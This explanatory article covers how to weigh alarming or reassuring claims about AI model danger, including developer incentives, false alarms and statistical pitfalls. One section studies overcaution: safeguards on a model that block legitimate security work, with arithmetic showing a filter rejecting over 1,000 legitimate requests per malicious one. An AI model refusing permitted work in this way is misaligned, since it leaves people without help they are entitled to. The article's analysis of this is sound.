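Regulation can give developers a motive to dismiss a hazard or to overstate it. When Axios reported on Astra, the US government was developing a process for evaluating models before release, and companies didn't yet know how long reviews would take. If an alarming result could mean a long delay, a developer gains by finding that its model is below the threshold. A developer that already has expensive safeguards might instead gain from alarm if it leads to rules that raise its competitors' costs. These motives are plausible, but it's hard to show that they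 influenced any particular statement.

Warning that a model is dangerous can also bring its developer publicity. Mythos made news partly because Anthropic said it was too dangerous to release, and Anthropic planned to charge participating organisations for the model once their free credits ran out. Critics have interests too. Peppin and colleagues has 13 authors, four of whom worked at Cohere or Mistral, which build language models and could be hurt by restrictions on them. These interests don't change the evidence, including the fact that the 2023 experiment had no internet-only group.

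To allow for a company's incentives, readers can ask how often it would make the same statement if the statement were false. They don't need to guess whether the company is sincere. Suppose a company would issue a warning about 80% of dangerous models and, because warnings attract attention, 40% of harmless ones. A warning then raises a 30% probability of danger only to about 46%. If the company would give up most of a model's sales for 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, doing so would raise the same 30% to about 72%. Costly actions are better evidence than announcements, although the company may lose less money than it seems to if it can sell limited access at a high price.

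### Does repeated alarm wear out attention?

People often say that overstating a hazard makes others sceptical and less careful, but there is little direct evidence of this for AI. One reader of Marcus recalled rumours in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 was too dangerous to release, and called such claims "a common trick to grab headlines". Epoch AI mentions the argument that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos on many tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. These examples show that some people have become sceptical, but not that warnings caused their scepticism or that they now take fewer precautions.

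A researcher could test this by showing people different numbers of past warnings that came to nothing, then measuring how they respond to a new one. Data on how quickly companies install urgent software updates after each successive AI warning would be better, because it would measure real-world behavior.

False alarms are unavoidable if developers warn early, as they should when the possible harm is severe. Suppose a developer issues ten warnings, each about a different capability that its model has a 10% chance of having. If the ten cases are independent, there's a 35% chance that the model has none of these capabilities, even though every estimate was right. Readers would then conclude that the developer exaggerates risks if the warnings had left out the 10% estimate, but would have no reason to if the warnings had included it.

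Security teams already have more alerts than they can treat as emergencies. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in an interview carried by Asharq Al-Awsat that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of software flaws and that AI tools produce "a lot of noise". A count of thousands of flaws therefore overstates the number of likely attacks. But he added that attackers now exploit flaws within hours or days instead of months, so the few that matter need faster attention.

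### What over-restriction costs

Safeguards against a capability that a model may not have can still block legitimate users. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it acknowledged that its coming safeguards would affect the legitimate work of some security professionals. In October 2026 it expanded a programme, with three levels of access, under which approved professionals have fewer requests blocked. This is evidence that safeguards hinder legitimate work, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much.

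The rarer misuse is, the more legitimate requests a filter blocks for each malicious one. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and only 1% of legitimate ones. It will block more than 1,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one it blocks. This may be worthwhile if the malicious request could cause a disaster and legitimate users lose only a few minutes, but it's harder to justify if a blocked researcher has to abandon a project.

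Defenders who can't use a model may also stay exposed for longer. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos, claimed that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. The company was an official partner in Anthropic's project and sells security products, so it isn't a neutral judge. But if the claim is even partly right, organisations without access missed a much faster way to find their weaknesses. Approving users individually reduces this problem, though small organisations may struggle to apply.

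### Tests for any claim

A reader who meets an alarming or reassuring claim about an AI model can ask:

- Would the evidence have looked much the same if the claim were false?
- What did the researchers compare the model with?
- How large an effect could the study have missed, and how small an effect would fit its results?
- Did the test use the same build, tools and kind of target as the claim?
- Do words such as "significant", "critical" or "risk" change meaning between the results and the conclusion?
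- Has the person making the claim said what would change their mind?

In the trial of Model A, 22 of 60 graduates grew yeast with the model and 12 of 60 did so without it. A headline could describe this result as "AI nearly doubles beginners' success in the lab" or as "Study finds no significant benefit from AI in the lab".

A journalist could defend reporting these data as a danger or as an all-clear. A standard chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small samples, gives about 0.07, which isn't. The choice of test shouldn't turn a danger into an all-clear, because the data are the same.

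Both headlines are weak on effect size. The trial's 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.0 to 3.4, so the results fit anything from almost no benefit to more than a tripling. The phrase "the lab" also suggests a broader test than growing one harmless yeast culture. A fairer headline would be "AI may help beginners grow yeast, but small trial can't say how much".
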